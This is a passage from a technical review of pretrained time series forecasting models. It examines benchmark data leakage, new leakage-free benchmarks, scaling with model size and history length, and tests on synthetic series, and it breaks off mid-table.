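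Overlaps are hard to spot because datasets change names and scales as they move between archives. Electricity is also called ECL and ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014. Another public dataset is part of the Australian demand data, divided by 1,000. Conversely, two archives each hold a 2015 dataset of car rides with the same name and cited source, but one contains Uber rides and the other Lyft rides. Developers who want to exclude test data therefore have to compare the actual values. The developers of TiRex and Toto could not be sure about one solar power dataset and left it out as a precaution.

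### Large effects in some experiments

Aksu and colleagues, who built GIFT-Eval, also published a pretraining collection of about 230 billion points that leaves out the benchmark's data. They trained Moirai on a collection with no overlap and compared it with the published Moirai, whose training data had included a small part of the benchmark (0.1%, according to Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues). The published model's mean absolute percentage error (the average error as a share of the true value) was lower by 8 percentage points at short horizons, 15 at medium and 29 at long ones. By model size, the gap was 4 points for the small version, 13 for the medium and 34 for the large.

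Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more from leakage, but the scores behind their averages are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Three of the large model's twelve settings account for 64% of the gap in error between its clean and leaking versions. In those three, the clean large model had two to three times the error of the clean middle-sized one, which widens the gap regardless of what the leaking model learned. On a taxi dataset at the medium horizon, the leaking model did worse than the clean one at all three sizes. The published table also lists the same six pairs of scores under two datasets, probably because of a copying error.

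The FoundTS benchmark became a second, unintended test because it included three datasets that TimesFM and two other models had seen in pretraining. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues report that these models had an advantage of 47 to 184% on those datasets, against 0.3 to 14% on the clean ones. They describe this as a reduction in error, but error cannot fall by more than 100%, so the percentages presumably show how much higher the other models' errors were.

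One test measured indirect leakage using a small Transformer trained from scratch on 484 series, including seven stock indices such as the German DAX. One version was trained on the indices up to December 2019 and the other up to December 2020. Both then forecast the American S&P 500 for 2020, which was in neither version's training data. Until 1 May, during the Covid crash, the version with the later data had a 12% lower average error and was better in eight of ten runs. After that date the average errors were equal, although single runs ranged from 36% better to 61% worse. The later index data made up only about 1,600 of the 206,000 training values.

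The effect was larger in an earlier test by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid. They withheld the metro series and trained on bus, road and train data. When the training data covered the metro's test period, the error on the metro series fell by 43%. Nearly all the training series rose and fell with the metro series, so these conditions were close to the most favourable for leakage.

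### Forecasting 2026 with models from 2025

A test on data that did not exist when the models were trained rules out direct leakage. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested thirteen forecasters on data from after 1 January 2026. Six were pretrained (two sizes of Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5, TimesFM-3 and Moirai 2.0), four were classical (seasonal naive, Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA), and three were trained on each dataset (the neural networks LSTM and N-BEATS, and the boosted-tree model LightGBM). The data were Wikipedia page views, weather, air quality, electricity from the Danish grid and exchange rates. The table gives the mean MASE of the best model of each kind.

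| Data | Best classical | Best trained on the dataset | Best pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, daily | 0.928 (AutoARIMA) | 0.870 (N-BEATS) | 0.689 (TimesFM-3) |
| Wikipedia, weekly | 1.499 (Theta) | 1.202 (LSTM) | 1.073 (TimesFM-3) |
| Wikipedia, monthly | 0.746 (Theta) | 0.786 (LSTM) | 0.620 (Chronos-2) |
| Weather, hourly | 1.191 (AutoARIMA) | 1.093 (N-BEATS) | 1.043 (Chronos-2) |
| Air quality, hourly | 1.024 (AutoARIMA) | 0.903 (N-BEATS) | 0.895 (Chronos-2) |
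| Danish electricity, hourly | 1.045 (Theta) | 1.227 (N-BEATS) | 1.155 (Chronos-2) |
| Exchange rates, daily | 2.405 (seasonal naive) | 2.539 (N-BEATS) | 2.390 (Chronos-2) |

Pretrained models had the best average rank in five of the seven groups. Theta ranked first on Danish electricity, though several pretrained models were statistically tied with it. On exchange rates, no method was distinguishable from any other, including seasonal naive. Moghadasi and Ghaderi emphasise the pretrained models' lead over the classical methods, which reaches 28% on weekly Wikipedia data. The lead over networks trained on each dataset is smaller, at 11% on weekly Wikipedia data, 5% on weather and 1% on air quality. The test did not include a linear forecaster.

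Moghadasi and Ghaderi write that all six pretrained models came out before 1 January 2026. This is doubtful for TimesFM-3, because its report dates from 2026 and Datadog was still comparing its own models with TimesFM 2.5 in June of that year. The results barely depend on TimesFM-3, however, since TimesFM 2.5 has almost the same scores, for example 0.695 on daily Wikipedia data.

The pretrained models' lead was largest on Wikipedia page views, which make up most of TimesFM's training collection, about 100 billion values up to late 2023. Moghadasi and Ghaderi first checked whether properties of the series, rather than exposure during pretraining, could explain this, but neither seasonal strength nor irregularity matched the pattern of wins. They then compared the pretrained models with one another on the same series, to cancel out differences in difficulty. The TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places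 ahead of the Chronos models on Wikipedia and 0.09 places ahead on the rest.

That difference is statistically clear but small, and it can explain only a small part of the lead on Wikipedia. Chronos-2 beat the best classical method there by 21% on daily data and 26% on weekly data, compared with 26% and 28% for TimesFM-3, so models with different training collections share most of the advantage. Moghadasi and Ghaderi call the link with the training data an association and note that they tested only one starting date. They conclude that a benchmark should hold out whole domains as well as later dates, which requires developers to disclose what they trained on.

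In the same test, the pretrained models' prediction intervals were generally too narrow, a weakness that has little to do with leakage. Intervals that should contain 80% of outcomes contained 71% on average for Moirai 2.0 and 89% for Theta.

### Rain gauges and planted copies

A model's scores on new data cannot show how much leakage inflated its older scores, because the new data may be easier or harder to forecast. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) found this problem in daily rainfall data from the United States. Windows from 2024 onwards were easier to forecast than older windows from the same stations, and this gap was about twice the difference they were trying to measure.

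Yang and colleagues compared two groups of American rain gauges over the same years, 2010 to 2014. The first group is in the training files of the original Chronos, and they matched 299 windows to those files day by day. Another 300 windows came from gauges in the same national network that are not in the files, typically 39 km from the nearest gauge that is. Each window had 512 days of history and 64 days to forecast.

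The usual error measures could barely distinguish the models, because about 73% of days are dry and the median forecast is almost always zero rain. The smallest Chronos model had exactly the same MASE as each larger one on more than 97% of the windows. Yang and colleagues instead used the model's training loss, cross-entropy, which is high when the model gave a low probability to what happened.

At all four model sizes, Chronos had slightly higher loss on gauges it had trained on than on gauges it had not. The gauges it had trained on were harder to forecast, and after adjusting for difficulty, the data were compatible with a training advantage of at most 4.8 to 5.2%. Allowing for storms that hit several gauges at once raised this limit to between 5.2 and 5.7%. Five models from other families, which had apparently trained on neither group, also forecast the first group less accurately, and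 comparing Chronos with them gave a limit of 5.8%. The study could reliably detect only a true advantage of 11.5% or more, and it covered one model family and one kind of measurement.

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues continued training six released models on a set of 8,000 ordinary windows and 180 planted ones. Each planted window appeared 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 times, as exact copies, near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.99, or blends with another series. Over ten passes through the set, a model saw a planted window between 10 and 320 times. They counted an effect as detectable if at least four of ten planted windows improved more than 95% of the windows the model never trained on did, or if the average improvement was clearly larger.

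| Model | Exact copies | Near-duplicates | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, 46 million parameters | 20 exposures | none | none |
| Chronos, 709 million | 20 | none | none |
| TimesFM 1.0 and 2.0 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | none | 10, but not at higher doses |
| Moirai, small version | none | none | none |

Exact copies became detectable after 8 exposures in the larger Chronos and 9 in TimesFM 1.0, the two models scored after every pass. The effect then grew quickly. In the smaller Chronos, it was 2% of the loss at 10 exposures and 17% at 20.

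They estimate that the original pretraining of Chronos included each day of a rain record about 1.2 times, and a complete window almost never. This would explain why Chronos had no visible advantage on the gauges in its training files. The planted copies made up 19% of the training set and came last in training, so real pretraining would probably need more repetitions to have the same effect. The margin is smaller for TimesFM, because its training made several passes over the data and included near-duplicates and blends.

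### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the effect range from less than 6% to more than 40%, partly because the experiments compare different things. Yang and colleagues compared two groups of gauges that were equally familiar to Chronos, apart from its having seen the records of one group. Whatever Chronos had learned about American rain helped on both, so the difference between them reflects only the benefit of having seen the particular records. The two versions of Moirai were trained on different collections, so the gap between them also includes the effects of familiarity with the source and of any other difference between the collections.

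It is also unclear which benchmark data the published Moirai was pretrained on. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues describe the leaked material as part of the evaluation data, while Yang and colleagues describe it as the benchmark's training splits, which are the earlier parts of the same series. If the second description is right, the published Moirai had access to roughly the same data as a fitted linear forecaster. Those earlier data help a lot with road sensors, where the daily profile persists from one month to the next, but little with rainfall, because a gauge's record from 2012 can't be used to predict the date of the next storm.

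How often a model sees the data during training also matters. The Transformer in the stock market test made between 2 and 20 passes over a small training set, whereas Chronos saw each rainy day about once. The stock market test also used an event that gave all the indices nearly the same curve. In an ordinary month, one index would have contained much less information about the others.

The error measures also differ. Percentage errors can become very large where the true values are close to zero, and a 5% change in cross-entropy does not correspond to a 5% change in MSE or MASE. The estimates don't contradict each other, but none can be used to correct a published score on Electricity or ETTh1. Those datasets have stable cycles, like the road-sensor data, so familiarity with the data probably helps more there than on rainfall.

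### New datasets: TIME and TempusBench

A benchmark can avoid the old datasets instead of estimating leakage. *It's TIME* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines 98 tasks on 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. It leaves out ETTh1, Electricity, Traffic and Weather. The new data include free spaces in 354 Singapore car parks, traffic in Finland, ocean currents off Australia and American oil prices. A program flagged series that were nearly constant or looked like pure noise, and people decided which to remove with the help of a language model. The horizons are chosen to suit the use of each forecast, such as four hours, a day and a week for the car parks.

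In TIME, "fresh" data are rarely used in benchmarks but not necessarily recent. One dataset covers online sales from 2009 to 2011, and another covers American commodity production, mostly from the early to mid-20th century. Developers could have collected such data because they were public long before the models were trained. Only data recorded after a model's training can guarantee that there was no leakage, though Qiao and colleagues describe the benchmark as leakage-free.

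They tested twelve pretrained models zero-shot. The scores are relative to seasonal naive, as on GIFT-Eval.

| Model | Release | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | October 2025 | 0.662 | 0.556 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | October 2025 | 0.669 | 0.567 |
| TiRex | May 2025 | 0.683 | 0.573 |
| Toto, first version | May 2025 | 0.698 | 0.584 |
| Moirai 2.0 | August 2025 | 0.703 | 0.588 |
| TimesFM 1.0 | May 2024 | 0.788 | 0.689 |
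| Moirai, first version | June 2024 | 0.826 | 0.666 |

Newer versions consistently beat older ones from the same developer, so increased contamination of the training data was not the only reason for progress on older benchmarks. The models also still beat seasonal naive on the new data. Chronos-2 has a relative MASE of 0.698 on GIFT-Eval, slightly worse than on TIME, but its CRPS of 0.485 is better than on TIME. The tasks differ too much for this comparison to isolate leakage, but a large general inflation of GIFT-Eval scores would be hard to reconcile with these results. The ranking also changed when Qiao and colleagues averaged over individual variates instead of tasks. They warn that a nearly flat forecast can score well on volatile series without capturing any of the movement.

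TIME's only baseline is seasonal naive, while TempusBench, from Goktas and colleagues, includes tuned classical and machine learning baselines for its 73 new datasets. The next table gives each model's win rate on MASE, which is roughly the share of its comparisons with other models that it wins.

| Model | One series | Several series | With extra inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 75% | 86% | 68% |
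| TimesFM 2.5 | 73% | 84% | 65% |
| Chronos-2 | 67% | 81% | 79% |
| iTransformer, fitted | 44% | 45% | 39% |
| ARIMA | 42% | 34% | 57% |
| Time-MoE, 200 million parameters | 36% | 29% | 33% |
| Seasonal naive | 30% | 25% | 32% |

The leading pretrained models are well ahead of ARIMA on data they had presumably not seen. Time-MoE, which was level with fitted linear models on two of the ETT sets, is behind ARIMA in all three columns. Some entries look faulty, however, because both sizes of Time-MoE have identical win rates throughout, and Sundial, a mid-table model in TIME, wins at most 3% of its comparisons. Win rates also don't show how much a model wins by. Neither benchmark reports a score for a linear forecaster such as DLinear, so the comparison that started the debate in 2022 is still missing on new data.

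### Toto 2.0 as a natural control

Khwaja and colleagues pretrained Datadog's Toto 2.0 only on the company's own monitoring data and synthetic series, so it saw no public benchmark series during pretraining. It led the pretrained models on GIFT-Eval in June 2026, before TimesFM-3 overtook it. High scores on that benchmark therefore do not require leaked data, but this result cannot show whether leakage raised other models' scores.

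The control is not fully independent of GIFT-Eval, because Khwaja and colleagues chose its settings by training many versions of a 10-million-parameter model and scoring each on the benchmark's validation set. They searched in four rounds, for the architecture, the data mixture, the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule. The search could set any data source's share to zero, which is how public data came to be left out. A few dozen settings cannot store the benchmark's series, but the search favours settings that suit the benchmark's mix of datasets.

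Khwaja and colleagues did not tune Toto 2.0 on TIME, so results there can help check whether tuning gave the model an advantage specific to GIFT-Eval. If it had, the model's lead over Chronos-2 would probably be larger on GIFT-Eval than on TIME. The largest Toto 2.0 leads by 2% on GIFT-Eval and by 4% on TIME, where its CRPS is 0.532. Two people co-wrote both TIME and the Toto 2.0 report, so replication by others would be useful.

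GIFT-Eval also includes cloud computing data that resemble Datadog's own measurements, so Toto 2.0 is still tested partly on familiar kinds of data. The fine-tuned version cannot serve as a control for exposure to benchmark data, because its fine-tuning mix is 45% public data and 15% GIFT-Eval's own training splits.

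## Experiments on model size and length of history

Language models become more accurate as developers add parameters and training data, and developers of pretrained forecasters hoped for the same effect. In early results, however, the larger version of a forecaster often had about the same error as the smaller one. This matters for the comparison with linear models because, if a forecaster with a few million parameters does as well as one with billions, the benchmark series probably contain little beyond the cycles and trends that a small model can already use.

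### One recipe at five sizes

Khwaja and colleagues trained all five versions of Toto 2.0 with the same settings. The table gives each version's CRPS rank, its average place among the competing models over all tasks of a benchmark, where lower is better. Width is the length of the vector that represents each patch.

| Parameters | Width | Layers | Training steps | Rank on GIFT-Eval | Rank on BOOM |
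|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 256 | 4 | 400,000 | – | 7.17 |
| 22 million | 512 | 6 | 400,000 | 26.8 | 5.53 |
| 313 million | 1,024 | 24 | 600,500 | 21.4 | 4.26 |
| 1 billion | 1,536 | 36 | 600,500 | 21.1 | 3.96 |
| 2.5 billion | 2,048 | 48 | 600,500 | 20.3 | 3.88 |

Each version ranks ahead of the next smaller one on both benchmarks. The new version with 22 million parameters also ranks ahead of the first Toto on both, which has 151 million parameters and ranks of 35.1 and 6.94.

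Most of the gain from size comes at the lower end. On GIFT-Eval, going from 22 million to 313 million parameters improves the rank by 5.4 places, and the next eightfold increase improves it by 1.1. The first increase also changed the amount of training, because the two smallest versions were trained on only 3.4 trillion values instead of 5.04 trillion. Khwaja and colleagues write that these two versions had converged by then. If so, longer training would not have closed much of the gap. The three largest versions had the same data and number of training steps, so they give the cleanest comparison, and among them size helps a little.

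Larger versions are not consistently better on TIME, the benchmark of rarely used datasets. The largest version has the best CRPS, but the 313-million-parameter version has the lowest MASE of the family and ranks ahead of the 1-billion-parameter version on both metrics. These differences are small and could be due to chance. Still, on unfamiliar data, there is no clear gain beyond 313 million parameters in point forecasts, which are what linear models compete on.

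Why did this family improve with size when others had not? Khwaja and colleagues credit the way they set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Suppose a neuron adds up $d$ inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If a training step moves all $d$ weights by the same small amount in a useful direction, the output moves $d$ times as far. The same learning rate is then eight times as strong at a width of 2,048 as at 256, and a setting that suits the small model can ruin the large one. Their method, u-μP, writes each weight inside the network as a fixed multiplier times a trained number $w$:

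$$W = A\,w, \qquad A \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \text{change in } w \propto \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each step then changes $W$ in proportion to $\eta/d$, and the output moves about equally far at any width. The team could therefore reuse the settings from its 10-million-parameter test model at all five sizes. The transfer was not quite automatic, because the team used a larger stabilising constant for the two biggest versions.

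The team changed several other things at the same time. The first Toto described the future with a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, which became numerically unstable as the model grew, so Toto 2.0 forecasts quantiles instead. It is trained with the pinball loss, whose gradient doesn't depend on the size of the error. For the 0.9 quantile, the gradient is −0.9 when the outcome lands above the forecast and 0.1 when it lands below. Khwaja and colleagues argue that the usual optimiser handles such gradients badly, and they switched to one that balances the updates across neurons. They report no second family of models trained without these changes, so their results show that the recipe as a whole works at every size but don't show which part of it matters.

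### Larger models that did worse

Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the TFB benchmark, reached the opposite result in *The Few Govern the Many*. They built Transformers of several sizes that take 336 steps of history and forecast the next 96. They trained some on one dataset at a time and others on a mixture of 41 datasets. The table gives the average MSE for three sizes, first on the datasets used in training and then on eight datasets that no model had trained on.

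| Parameters | Familiar data, separate training | Familiar data, mixed training | Unseen data, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 0.229 | 0.226 | 0.777 |
| 600 million | 0.248 | 0.250 | 0.815 |
| 1.73 billion | 0.254 | 0.254 | 0.872 |

With mixed training, the largest model's error is 13% higher than the smallest's on familiar data and 12% higher on unseen data. Qiu and colleagues call this the scaling paradox. It did not hold for the language models they adapted to forecasting, whose error with mixed training fell as size increased, from 0.237 to 0.223. The preprint's abstract states that larger models do not do better, while the abstract of the ICML 2026 version, *Revealing Scaling Paradox in Large-scale Time Series Models*, states more cautiously that they do not always do better.

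Qiu and colleagues suspected that most layers of the large models contribute little. They scored each layer by how much it changes the data passing through it and how varied its attention heads are, kept the highest-scoring quarter of the largest model's layers, and trained the shortened model again. Its error on familiar data fell from 0.254 to 0.224, about the same as the 128-million model's. But the extra round of training, which the original model did not get, could explain some of the improvement.

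Their test on released models avoids this problem because they fine-tuned both the full and the shortened versions. With 67 to 81% of their layers removed, Chronos, Moirai, Sundial and the first TimesFM still forecast better than the full versions, usually by 1 to 4%. So many of these models' layers are unnecessary for long-horizon benchmarks after fine-tuning. The test doesn't show whether those layers help when there is no data to fine-tune on.

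### A tiny model and a very large one

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reverso*, instead pretrained small models, with 0.2, 0.55 and 2.6 million parameters. The smallest has fewer parameters than a DLinear with a window of 336 and a horizon of 720. Reverso's layers alternate between long convolutions, which apply the same weights at every position, and linear recurrent layers, which carry a summary of the series forward and update it at every step. Its output layer uses attention, but the model is not a Transformer. The input covers a long history without being long itself, because it holds the latest 2,048 values, every second one of the latest 4,096, every fourth of the latest 8,192 and every eighth of the latest 16,384.

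On GIFT-Eval, the 2.6-million-parameter version of Reverso has a MASE of 0.706 relative to seasonal naive, against 0.696 for the largest Toto 2.0, which has almost a thousand times as many parameters. Reverso's score may slightly overstate its accuracy, because four repeated training runs scored between 0.710 and 0.713. On the 21 datasets with long series, Reverso's average of 0.691 was better than that of TimesFM 2.5 (0.700) and of Xihe-Max, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (0.701). The larger models did better at short horizons, on short series and in probabilistic forecasts. After Fu and colleagues retrained Reverso's output layer to produce quantiles, its CRPS was 0.499, compared with 0.476 for the largest Toto 2.0.

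Reverso also does well on the older benchmarks. Its mean absolute error averaged over six long-horizon datasets is 0.322, compared with 0.317 for Chronos-2 (120 million parameters) and 0.338 for Sundial (444 million). Reverso's two smaller versions score 0.325 and 0.333. On ETTm2, even the version with 0.2 million parameters has a lower error than the fitted NLinear, at 0.311 against 0.315. The largest Time-MoE, used zero-shot, did not have a lower error than NLinear on this dataset. Some of Reverso's accuracy comes from hand-designed steps at forecast time. It forecasts each series and its mirror image and averages the two, and it downsamples the input if the dominant cycle is too long for the window.

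Timer-S1, by Liu and colleagues, is the largest of these models, with 8.3 billion parameters in total. On GIFT-Eval, it has a CRPS of 0.485 and a MASE of 0.693. TiRex-2 has a lower CRPS, 0.478, with a hundredth of the stored parameters, and TimesFM-3 has a CRPS of 0.456 with 330 million parameters. Timer-S1's CRPS also fell during development while its size stayed the same. It was 0.512 after pretraining, 0.496 after further training that put more weight on the near future, and 0.485 after the team extended the input from 2,880 to 11,520 steps.

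Liu and colleagues attribute the weak returns to model size to forecasting the whole horizon at once, because one representation then has to serve both near and distant steps. Toto 2.0 forecasts this way and still improved up to 2.5 billion parameters, so single-pass forecasting does not completely prevent gains from size. The small gain beyond 313 million parameters is consistent with single-pass forecasting limiting those gains.

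### Recipe, data or loss

Three families trained at several sizes, with different outcomes, allow some narrowing down of the causes.

| | Toto 2.0 | Transformers of Qiu and colleagues | Reverso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4 million to 2.5 billion | 128 million to 1.73 billion | 0.2 to 2.6 million |
| Training data | 3.4 to 5.0 trillion values | up to 6 billion values, at most three passes | collection of 230 billion values, plus synthetic series |
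| History in the input | 4,096 steps | 336 steps | up to 16,384 steps, thinned out |
| Loss | pinball | squared error | absolute error |
| Learning rate | adjusted to width | the same at every size | the same at every size |
| Error as size grows | falls | rises | falls |

The loss is the least likely cause. Reverso improved with size on absolute error, and the language models that Qiu and colleagues adapted did so on squared error. A bad choice of output can still keep a model from improving with size, as Khwaja and colleagues found with their mixture of distributions, but nothing suggests that squared error had that effect here.

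The amount of data is a much more plausible explanation. The 1.73-billion-parameter model had about 3.5 training values per parameter, or ten if it made all three passes over its data. The largest Toto 2.0 model had about 2,000. Qiu and colleagues trained models on 20 to 100% of each dataset. More data lowered the error of both small and large models but did not consistently narrow the gap between them. However, the largest of these datasets, Traffic, has 15 million values, which is less than 1% of the big model's parameter count, so the experiment cannot show what happens with trillions of values.

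The learning rate is the other strong candidate. Qiu and colleagues used a rate of 0.0001 for models with widths from 768 to 2,048, and Khwaja and colleagues cite work in which the best rate varies tenfold across widths. Reverso also used a single rate, but its widths range only from 32 to 128, and it had far more training data relative to its size.

Nobody has yet trained the Toto 2.0 family on 6 billion values, or given the models of Qiu and colleagues a learning rate suited to their width, so the effects of data quantity and learning rate can't yet be separated. The results are still compatible, because a larger forecaster can be better with enough data and careful settings but is easily worse without them. Reverso shows that scaling up successfully brings only modest gains on these benchmarks, at least for point forecasts.

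### A formula for size and history

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, measured the size of that prize. They took 21 released model versions, from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters, and ran them on 23 tasks from GIFT-Eval, including ETT, Electricity and Weather data. They varied the history from 128 to 8,192 steps and the horizon mostly from 48 to 720. This gave 18,768 results, which they averaged over tasks into 1,070 points. To these they fitted a formula with five constants:

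$$\log R = c - \left(\gamma + \beta \log N - q \log L\right)\log L + \alpha \log H$$

$R$ is the MASE relative to seasonal naive, $H$ the horizon, $L$ the length of history and $N$ the number of active parameters in millions. The logarithms are natural. The fitted values are $c = 0.966$, $\alpha = 0.0429$, $\gamma = 0.362$, $\beta = 0.00185$ and $q = 0.0222$.

The term with $\gamma$ lowers the error as the history grows, and the term with $q$ makes this gain shrink and eventually vanish. Only the term with $\beta$ contains the size of the model. It multiplies size by history, so a larger model gains more when it has more history. The term with $\alpha$ raises the relative error at longer horizons by the same proportion for every model.

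For a horizon of 96 and a history of 4,096 steps, the formula gives a relative MASE of 0.715 for a model with 4 million parameters and 0.648 for one with 2.5 billion. The second model has 625 times as many parameters. Only the $\beta$ term differs between them, so the effect of size is

$$e^{-0.001846 \,\times\, \ln 625 \,\times\, \ln 4096} = e^{-0.0988} = 0.906$$

or a reduction of about 9%. That is about 1% for every doubling of the model. The next table compares this with the effect of other changes.

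| Change | Predicted change in relative MASE |
|---|---|
| 625 times the parameters, with 4,096 steps of history | −9.4% |
| 625 times the parameters, with 512 steps of history | −7.1% |
| History from 512 to 4,096 steps, 100 million parameters | −9.4% |
| History from 4,096 to 8,192 steps, 100 million parameters | +1.0% |
| Horizon from 96 to 720 steps | +9.0% |

Eight times the history is thus worth as much as 625 times the parameters, provided that the history exists. The gain from history stops at a length that depends on the model:

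$$L_\star = \exp\left(\frac{\gamma + \beta \log N}{2q}\right)$$

This is about 3,700 steps for a model with 4 million parameters, 4,200 for 100 million and 4,800 for 2.5 billion. For hourly data, 4,200 steps are almost six months. A separate check on eight models and 12 tasks with complete histories agrees with the formula. Doubling the history from 1,024 to 2,048 steps lowered the error by 3.5%, and doubling it again to 4,096 lowered it by 1.3%. Doubling it beyond that slightly raised the error.

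The 9% gain is an uncertain estimate. When Dai and colleagues redrew the datasets at random and repeated the fit, $\beta$ ranged from 0.0009 to 0.0032, which corresponds to a gain of between 5 and 16%. Size therefore probably helps, but including it barely improves the formula's predictions. The average error on the 1,070 points is 10.1% with the size term and 10.0% without it. On 111 results from the public leaderboard, the errors are 12.8% with size and 13.0% without. Two models of the same size can easily differ by more than the formula predicts for a 625-fold difference in parameters. For example, the formula would put a model of Reverso's size about 10% behind the largest Toto 2.0, but the actual gap on GIFT-Eval is about 2%.

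In the most impressive test, the formula was fitted without Toto 2.0 and then used to predict how Toto 2.0's error falls with model size. The predictions were accurate to within 1.1% at 2,048 steps of history and 1.5% at 4,096. These figures are based on five points per curve, each averaged over all horizons. On the 150 individual points, the predictions were off by 11.5% on average. Without Toto 2.0, the estimate of $\beta$ also rests on just three families with more than one size (the first Moirai, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2), two of which have only two sizes each.

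The formula also implies that the scaling paradox comes from the training, not from a short history. The large models of Qiu and colleagues had only 336 steps of history. At that length, the formula predicts that a 13.5-fold increase in parameters lowers the error by 2.8%, compared with 3.9% at 4,096 steps. A short history therefore shrinks the gain from size but cannot explain their 13% loss.

Dai and colleagues explain the link between size and history with a small regression model. Suppose the next value depends on several unknown coefficients, and a forecaster is able to estimate the first $r$ of them from history. The variance of its error is then

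$$V_r(L) = \sigma^2 + \sum_{j \le r} \frac{a_j}{1 + b_j L} + \sum_{j > r} a_j$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise, $a_j$ is how much coefficient $j$ matters for the forecast, and $b_j$ is how quickly history reveals it. Take a noise of 1 and two coefficients with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.01$. With 100 steps of history, a forecaster that uses both has a variance of 1.50 and one that uses only the first has 1.75, a difference of 14%. With 1,000 steps, the variances are 1.09 and 1.55, and the difference is 29%. Longer history therefore rewards the more capable forecaster. The step from "more capable" to "larger" is an assumption, and Dai and colleagues examine how pretrained models use their history in separate experiments on activations inside TimesFM 2.5.

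### The same history for fitted and pretrained models

A long history can serve as input to a pretrained forecaster or as training data for a fitted one. Dai and colleagues compared the two uses on the same 23 tasks. They fitted DLinear and PatchTST to the last 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192 values before the test period and gave nine pretrained models equally long inputs. The horizons were 96, 192 and 336 steps.

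At a horizon of 96, DLinear's relative MASE was 1.042 with 1,024 steps of history, which is worse than seasonal naive, and 0.931 with 8,192. PatchTST improved less over the same range, from 0.885 to 0.833. The pretrained models' mean and median errors were lower than either fitted model's error for every history length and horizon, though PatchTST's gap to them narrowed as the history grew. The formula gives a pretrained model with 100 million parameters a relative MASE of about 0.71 with 1,024 steps and 0.69 with 8,192.

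The test puts the fitted models at an important disadvantage because they forecast from only the latest 96 values, however long their training history. On six of the 23 tasks, the data come every five or ten minutes, so 96 steps cover less than a day and a linear model cannot even copy the value from the same time the day before. Earlier experiments had shown that linear models need windows several times as long.

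In a second experiment, Dai and colleagues gave each model either 96 or 512 steps of input to forecast the next 96. The fitted and fine-tuned models in the table trained on 8,192 values.

| Model | Input of 96 steps | Input of 512 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear, fitted | 1.040 | 0.883 |
| PatchTST, fitted | 0.914 | 0.849 |
| TimesFM 2.5, zero-shot | 1.043 | 0.804 |
| TimesFM 2.5, fine-tuned | 0.819 | 0.754 |

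With 96 steps of input, zero-shot TimesFM 2.5 is no better than DLinear and clearly worse than PatchTST. With 512 steps, it is 9% better than DLinear and 5% better than PatchTST. The pretrained model's zero-shot advantage thus depends on a long input history. Fine-tuning reduces this dependence. It lowered the error of TimesFM by about 21% with the short input and 7% with the long one, as one would expect if the weights can store what the model would otherwise have to infer from its input.

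The fitted models would probably do better with more careful training. DLinear's error was 0.931 in the first experiment and 1.040 in the second, with the same 96-step input and 8,192 values of history, and PatchTST's was 0.833 and 0.914. In the first experiment, Dai and colleagues used validation data to choose the length of training and then refitted on the whole history. In the second, they skipped the refit and gave every model the same budget of updates. If a 512-step input cut the better DLinear's error by the same 15% as in the table, its error would be about 0.79. That would be level with zero-shot TimesFM on 512 steps, but still well behind what the formula gives for pretrained models with thousands of steps. This is a guess, since no one ran that combination. The comparison also omits stronger linear forecasters, the ridge regressions and normalised closed-form models that did best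 on the long-horizon benchmarks.

The horizons also stop at 336 steps. Against Time-MoE, the fitted linear models had their clearest lead at 720.

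## Tests on series whose rule is known

Researchers who generate a series from a formula know the rule behind the data and the lowest possible error, neither of which is known for a public benchmark. They can therefore compare a forecast with the best possible one. The generated series also cannot have leaked into any pretraining collection. If the researchers change one property at a time, they can trace a failure to that property.

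A pretrained model's training data may still include many series of the same kind, since Toto 2.0 and TimesFM-3 were both trained partly on synthetic series. The tests therefore rule out memorised values but not earlier training on the same type of pattern.

In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a set of such tests called SimpleTimeBench. It covers 28 processes: four trends, nine periodic signals, nine kinds of independent noise, and six random processes whose values depend on the past, such as a random walk. Models receive 208 values and forecast the next 48. Ghoroghchian and colleagues ran Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto zero-shot and divided each model's error by that of a simple forecast, either the average of the history or its last value.

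### Waves

A sum of ten sine waves follows a linear recurrence of order 20, so a linear forecaster with a long enough window can continue it exactly. In *SynTSBench* (2025), which tests models trained from scratch on artificial series, DLinear had an MSE of 0.00000000024 on such a sum, compared with 0.0005 for iTransformer, 0.008 for PatchTST and 0.77 for Autoformer. DLinear was the best of 15 models on seven of the ten periodic functions.

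Pretrained models also continue simple waves well. In *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026) gave Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 200 values of a slightly noisy sine wave and had them forecast the next 200. Both models kept the correct wavelength in all six tests, which used wavelengths from 5 to 100 steps. On SimpleTimeBench's sawtooth waves, Chronos-2's error was 3% of the error from forecasting the historical average. On a wave whose frequency changes over time, its error was 6% higher than the historical average's. A linear forecaster with fixed weights can't follow that wave either, because the right weights keep changing.

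Khwaja and colleagues tested how far ahead such forecasts stay accurate. They added together waves with periods of 500, 100 and 20 steps and had all five versions of Toto 2.0 forecast the next 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 steps. In training, the models had filled gaps of at most 16 patches, or 512 steps.

| Parameters | Behaviour on the mixture |
|---|---|
| 4 million | flat or noisy forecasts at long range |
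| 22 million | degrades by 4,096 steps |
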